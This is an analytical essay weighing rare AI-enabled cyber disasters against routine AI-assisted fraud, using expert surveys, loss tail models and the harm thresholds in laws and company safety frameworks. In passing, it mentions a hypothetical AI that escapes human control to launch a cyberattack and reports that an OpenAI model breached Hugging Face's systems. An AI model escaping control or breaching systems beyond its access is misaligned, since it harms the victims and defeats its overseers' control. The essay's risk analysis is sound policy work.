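### A survey that finds catastrophe likely

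Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a much broader survey from July 2026, in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from around the world about 24 AI risks. For 18 of the risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies and other organisations stayed on their current course.

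The survey combines cyberattacks with the development and use of weapons, including chemical and biological ones. The experts gave the whole group a 21% chance of catastrophe, and there is no separate figure for cyberattacks. Axios introduces the results as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but the definition of catastrophe also includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", neither of which requires any deaths. Few people are experts on all 24 risks, and those who agree to take part may be more worried than their colleagues.

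If each of the 18 risks would cause a separate event, the answers imply an average of at least 1.8 catastrophes in five years:

18 × 0.10 = 1.8

The average would be lower if one event could count under several risks, as a cyberattack by an AI that escaped human control might. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with past cyber losses. NotPetya cost about a tenth of the $100 billion threshold, and the disputed $37 billion estimate for SoBig is still below the threshold when converted to 2025 prices, at about $73 billion.

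The record alone isn't enough to rule out the 21% figure, which amounts to about 4.6% a year. At that rate, there would still be a 27% chance of going 28 years without a catastrophe. Past losses are also weak evidence about weapons or about what new AI systems could do.

The answers would be much easier to believe if many small losses could add up to a catastrophe. Cybercrime would then need to rise by only 4% to cross the threshold within five years:

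0.04 × $500 billion × 5 years = $100 billion

On that reading, 21% looks low, because the losses Anterola and colleagues estimate from the public release of a model like Mythos would pass $100 billion in about a year and a half, even if no single attack were as large as NotPetya.

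## Do rare disasters outweigh routine losses?

Rare disasters probably don't outweigh routine losses in expected dollars. Fraud and other cybercrime cost about $500 billion a year, while cyber disasters have averaged about $13 billion a year even by high estimates. For enormous attacks to add as much expected loss as a 20% rise in ordinary cybercrime, AI would have to make them far more likely. The better reasons for prioritizing disasters are harms these figures leave out, such as deaths and wars.

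### The figures side by side

The $13 billion spreads the cost of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list over the years from 1998 to 2025:

$356 billion ÷ 28 years ≈ $13 billion a year

If his estimates from before 2005 are ten times too high, the average is only about $3 billion.

| Harm | Expected loss per year | What AI might add per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other cybercrime | $500 billion | $100 billion if AI raises it by 20% |
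| Cyber disasters since 1998 | $3–13 billion | No estimate |
| Worms that damage data: past record and risk model | About $1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| The same worms: superforecasters' direct estimates | $10 billion | $23 billion |
| The same worms: experts' direct estimates | $15 billion | $52 billion |
| Espionage | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column mixes different kinds of numbers. The 20% is an illustration, and nobody has shown that AI has increased cybercrime by that much. The worm figures assume that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti put less weight on the direct estimates, whose starting points they find implausible.

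The rows also cover different costs: the worm estimates include lost business, and the cybercrime total mostly doesn't. Some criminal attacks, such as the one on Change Healthcare, belong in both the cybercrime total and the list of disasters. But these problems are unlikely to explain a nearly fortyfold gap.

The next table shows by how much the annual probability of one huge attack would have to rise, in percentage points, to add as much expected loss as a given rise in cybercrime.

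| Rise in cybercrime | Added loss per year | Equivalent for a $150 billion attack | Equivalent for a $1 trillion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1 billion | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 2% | $10 billion | 7 points | 1 point |
| 20% | $100 billion | 67 points | 10 points |

Raising the annual chance of a $150 billion attack by 67 percentage points would mean two more such attacks every three years, on average. Halstead and Righetti think $150 billion is roughly the most damage a worm could do today. For a $1 trillion attack, a rise of 10 percentage points would mean one more every decade. The median expert in their survey gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, so that chance would have to rise about a hundredfold to add 10 points.

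Worms would make up a larger share of the added harm if AI barely changed ordinary crime. A 2% rise in that crime would add no more than the top of the worm model's range. If AI helped defenders enough to keep fraud and hacking from rising, worms could account for most of the added harm.

Nobody can place espionage on this scale, because the value of the stolen secrets is unknown. If commercial secrets worth $200 billion were stolen every year, a 20% rise would add $40 billion, four times the worm model's highest figure. But the true loss could be $10 billion or several hundred billion, and state secrets have no price. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they could not price, including damage to national security, may exceed the harms they estimated in dollars.

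### What if the worst attacks are much worse than any so far?

An average of past losses is misleading if damage is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, huge losses make up much of the total. Halstead and Righetti expect damage from worms to be heavy-tailed because infections multiply.

Suppose defenders have a 50% chance of stopping a worm each time the number of infected computers doubles. Half of all worms then double at least once, a quarter at least twice and an eighth at least three times. The chance of reaching a given size halves each time that size doubles. Statisticians call this pattern a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. If defenders have only a 29% chance at each doubling, the exponent is 0.5 and large worms are more common.

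Two worms have done at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, a rate of about 13% a year. With a Pareto tail, the yearly chance of a larger loss is:

chance of losing at least L = 13% × ($1 billion ÷ L)^exponent

| Loss of at least | Yearly chance, exponent 1 | Yearly chance, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 13% | 13% |
| $10 billion | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| $1 trillion | 0.013% | 0.41% |

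Both columns fit a record of two attacks about equally well, yet they differ tenfold on the chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected loss from all events up to $1 trillion, in billions of dollars, is:

Exponent 1: 0.13 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.9

Exponent 0.5: 0.13 × (√1,000 − 1) ≈ 4.0

With an exponent of 1, events between $100 billion and $1 trillion make up a third of the expected loss. With an exponent of 0.5, they make up about 70%, although most people would never see one in their lifetime.

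The exponent is hard to pin down because there have been so few large attacks. Johansmeyer's list allows a rough estimate. The usual method divides the number of events by the sum of the natural logarithms of their costs, in billions. For the 22 events that cost at least $1 billion, this gives:

22 ÷ 43.1 ≈ 0.5

Dividing all the estimates from before 2005 by ten leaves 16 such events and a thinner tail:

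16 ÷ 20.9 ≈ 0.8

If the chance of a $1 billion loss is 13%, the superforecasters' 0.1% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion implies a tail exponent of about 0.7. Chance alone could shift either estimate from the list by 0.2 or more. The list also mixes worms with data thefts and an accidental outage, which may not follow the same pattern.

A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, but the number of vulnerable computers limits the damage a real worm can do. If that limit is $150 billion, the expected loss falls to between $0.7 billion and $1.5 billion, so the limit affects the expected loss about as much as the exponent does.

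In these estimates, a heavy tail does not reverse the comparison with ordinary crime. With an exponent of 0.5, allowing losses of up to $100 trillion, about a year of world output, raises the expected loss only to $41 billion. The 13% annual rate could be too low, since two attacks in 16 years are consistent with a true rate as high as one every two and a half years. It also counts only worms. Using Johansmeyer's 22 events in 28 years, with the same exponent and a limit of $1 trillion, gives an expected loss of about $24 billion a year. If AI tripled the number of such events, the expected loss would rise by $48 billion a year, about half as much as a 20% rise in cybercrime would add.

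AI could also make the tail heavier. If a worm spread faster than defenders could react, they would have less chance to stop it at each doubling, which would lower the exponent. Reaching $100 billion a year would take several pessimistic assumptions at once, but past losses can't rule them out.

### Reasons to give disasters more weight

In expected dollars, losing $1 billion every year is equal to losing $100 billion once a century. Many people would consider the second worse. But for rare disasters to match $100 billion of extra crime, each dollar in the worm model's range would have to count as much as $10 to $100 lost to crime. With the survey's higher figures, counting each dollar as $2 to $4 would be enough.

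A disaster's size alone doesn't justify giving it much extra weight, because a national disaster can cost the average victim less than an ordinary theft. A $100 billion blackout that affected 100 million people would cost each of them $1,000 on average. In the American survey behind the cybercrime estimate, victims of bank and card fraud lost an average of $3,546.

Simultaneous failure is a better reason to give rare disasters more weight. A hospital hit by ransomware can usually send patients to another hospital, and a power company can borrow repair crews from its neighbours. If the same attack has hit those neighbours too, recovery takes longer, and people may die who would have survived an isolated failure. US agencies typically value preventing a death at about $13 million, so 10,000 deaths would add about $130 billion to the cost of an attack.

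A large attack could also start a war. Suppose an attack on a power grid did $100 billion of damage and carried a 2% chance of a war that cost $10 trillion:

0.02 × $10 trillion = $200 billion

The risk of war would then be twice as costly as the blackout. The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable one. But fraud almost never carries a risk of war, and none of the estimates in the comparison includes that risk.

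Some of the money lost to fraud is a transfer to the fraudster, though few people would want to count a criminal's gain as a benefit to society. In England and Wales, stolen money makes up about 35% of the official cost of fraud against individuals. Leaving out the same share of an extra $100 billion in fraud losses would reduce it to $65 billion. The yearly chance of a $150 billion attack would still have to rise by 43 percentage points to add as much expected loss.

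Johansmeyer argues that economies can absorb cyber disasters as large as those seen so far. In 2003, the worst year on his list, they cost just over $130 billion, well under half of what natural disasters cost in 2024. He would put more effort into recovery, because the harm depends largely on how long systems stay down and whether victims can fund repairs. Past costs are less reassuring about a new kind of attack, because most of a country can still help after a hurricane but might not be able to after an attack on shared software.

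Halstead and Righetti point out that a major attack can also serve as a warning. Security improved after the worms of the early 2000s, and major worms became rare. A future attack might therefore prevent some later losses by prompting better security, though this would do little to offset the harm if the attack killed thousands of people.

### Reasons to give routine harm more weight

Criminals steal money every year, so the case for reducing fraud doesn't depend on guesses about tiny probabilities. This argument is stronger for the $500 billion total than for AI's share, which nobody has measured. Gradual harm normally gives people time to notice and respond, but they couldn't detect even a $100 billion rise with existing data.

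Dollar totals also don't show who bears the losses. Losing $1,000 takes 10% of the wealth of someone who has $10,000 and 0.1% of the wealth of someone who has $1 million. If equal percentage losses do equal harm, as economists often assume, the loss hurts the poorer victim about 100 times as much. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that AI could increase overall harm even if total defences improved, by protecting rich organisations while helping criminals attack weaker ones. Disasters can also hit poor people, as NotPetya did in Ukraine, so whether accounting for wealth makes routine losses matter more relative to disasters depends on who the victims of each are.

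Routine crime also funds more crime, because gangs can spend stolen money on better tools or more workers. A gang that steals $100 million a year could afford an elite exploit, for which brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million. Preventing fraud might therefore also slightly reduce the risk of a disaster. Lukosiute and colleagues add that a growing number of small crimes could become a systemic risk if it overwhelmed defenders and destroyed trust in online services.

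A weight of 10 or more per dollar is hard to justify for worms that mainly destroy data, because their damage, like that of fraud, is mostly financial. For an attack that could kill thousands of people or start a war, the dollar estimates omit the main reason to fear it. Assessing those harms directly makes more sense than choosing a weight large enough to stand in for them.

### Where laws and company policies set the bar

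Anterola and colleagues summarise California's SB 53 as covering risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. If each death is valued at $13 million, 50 deaths amount to $650 million, so the two thresholds are roughly consistent. However, California's dollar figure applies to property damage from a single incident. Much of NotPetya's cost was lost profit, which might not count.

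OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets a far higher threshold. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safeguards also address lesser harms.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, to qualify under OpenAI's framework, a danger must be severe, plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. More efficient versions of old scams probably wouldn't count as new, whatever their total cost. These criteria may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August after one of its models breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its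 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The higher the damage threshold, the rarer the events that meet it. In the Pareto example, a worm that does $1 billion of damage occurs about once every eight years, while one that does $100 billion occurs once every 77 to 770 years. GovAI's suggested threshold of $10 billion for attacks on the power grid falls between these two amounts.

The European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires them to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", but gives no dollar figure. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include a large increase in small attacks, since the wording doesn't require a single catastrophe. That reading is reasonable for hacking but less so for romance scams, which aren't sophisticated or, in the usual sense, cyberattacks.

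One company can therefore use several definitions. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the European code, and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Other Anthropic documents address the definitions in laws such as SB 53. The company has still acted on the risk of hacking by restricting access to Claude Mythos.

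In its September 2025 policy, Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm can include harm from many events, but the policy doesn't define how much harm is severe. Meta's 2025 framework is the clearest exception to the focus on disasters, because Jackson and colleagues list large-scale fraud among the outcomes it covers.

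| Rule | What counts | Could many small crimes count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage from one incident | No, unless one incident is large enough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Unlikely, because the danger must also be new |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Perhaps for hacking, but probably not for simple fraud |
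| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold for cyberattacks | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe added harm from high-impact attacks | Perhaps |
| Meta, 2025 | Listed outcomes, including large-scale fraud | Yes |

### How $100 billion of small crimes can escape

Suppose AI helps criminals carry out 10 million extra scams a year, each costing the victim $10,000:

10 million × $10,000 = $100 billion

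Each scam does one hundred-thousandth of the damage that California's test requires, so none of them counts. A single worm that destroyed $1.1 billion of property would count, although it would do only about 1% as much harm as all the scams combined. Changing the threshold would do little to fix this, because even a threshold of $1 million per incident would exclude every scam.

A test based on total yearly losses would catch AI models that cause many routine losses, but it could catch nearly all other software too. Even an ordinary translation program might add $1 billion a year in losses by helping scammers write to foreigners. A yearly test therefore needs a higher threshold than a test for one incident. It would also have to subtract the crime that AI prevents, or a model that did more good than harm could fail.

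Losses from many scams are also harder to attribute to a particular model than damage from a single worm. Investigators can study one worm and ask whether its author used that model. With 10 million scams, they would have to estimate how many would have happened anyway and which company's model the criminals used. If five companies' models each added $20 billion in losses, the total would be $100 billion, but each company could truthfully say that its own model fell short of that amount.

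Halstead and Righetti suggest that a company setting a threshold for misuse should count only the harm in roughly the first 6 to 12 months after a model's release, because criminals can later switch to open-weight models of similar ability. A yearly estimate of the harm from each major type of crime would fit that period. It would rely on expert judgement, as do estimates of what a worm might do. Companies could use it alongside a test for single disasters, and act on either without deciding how many scams equal a blackout.
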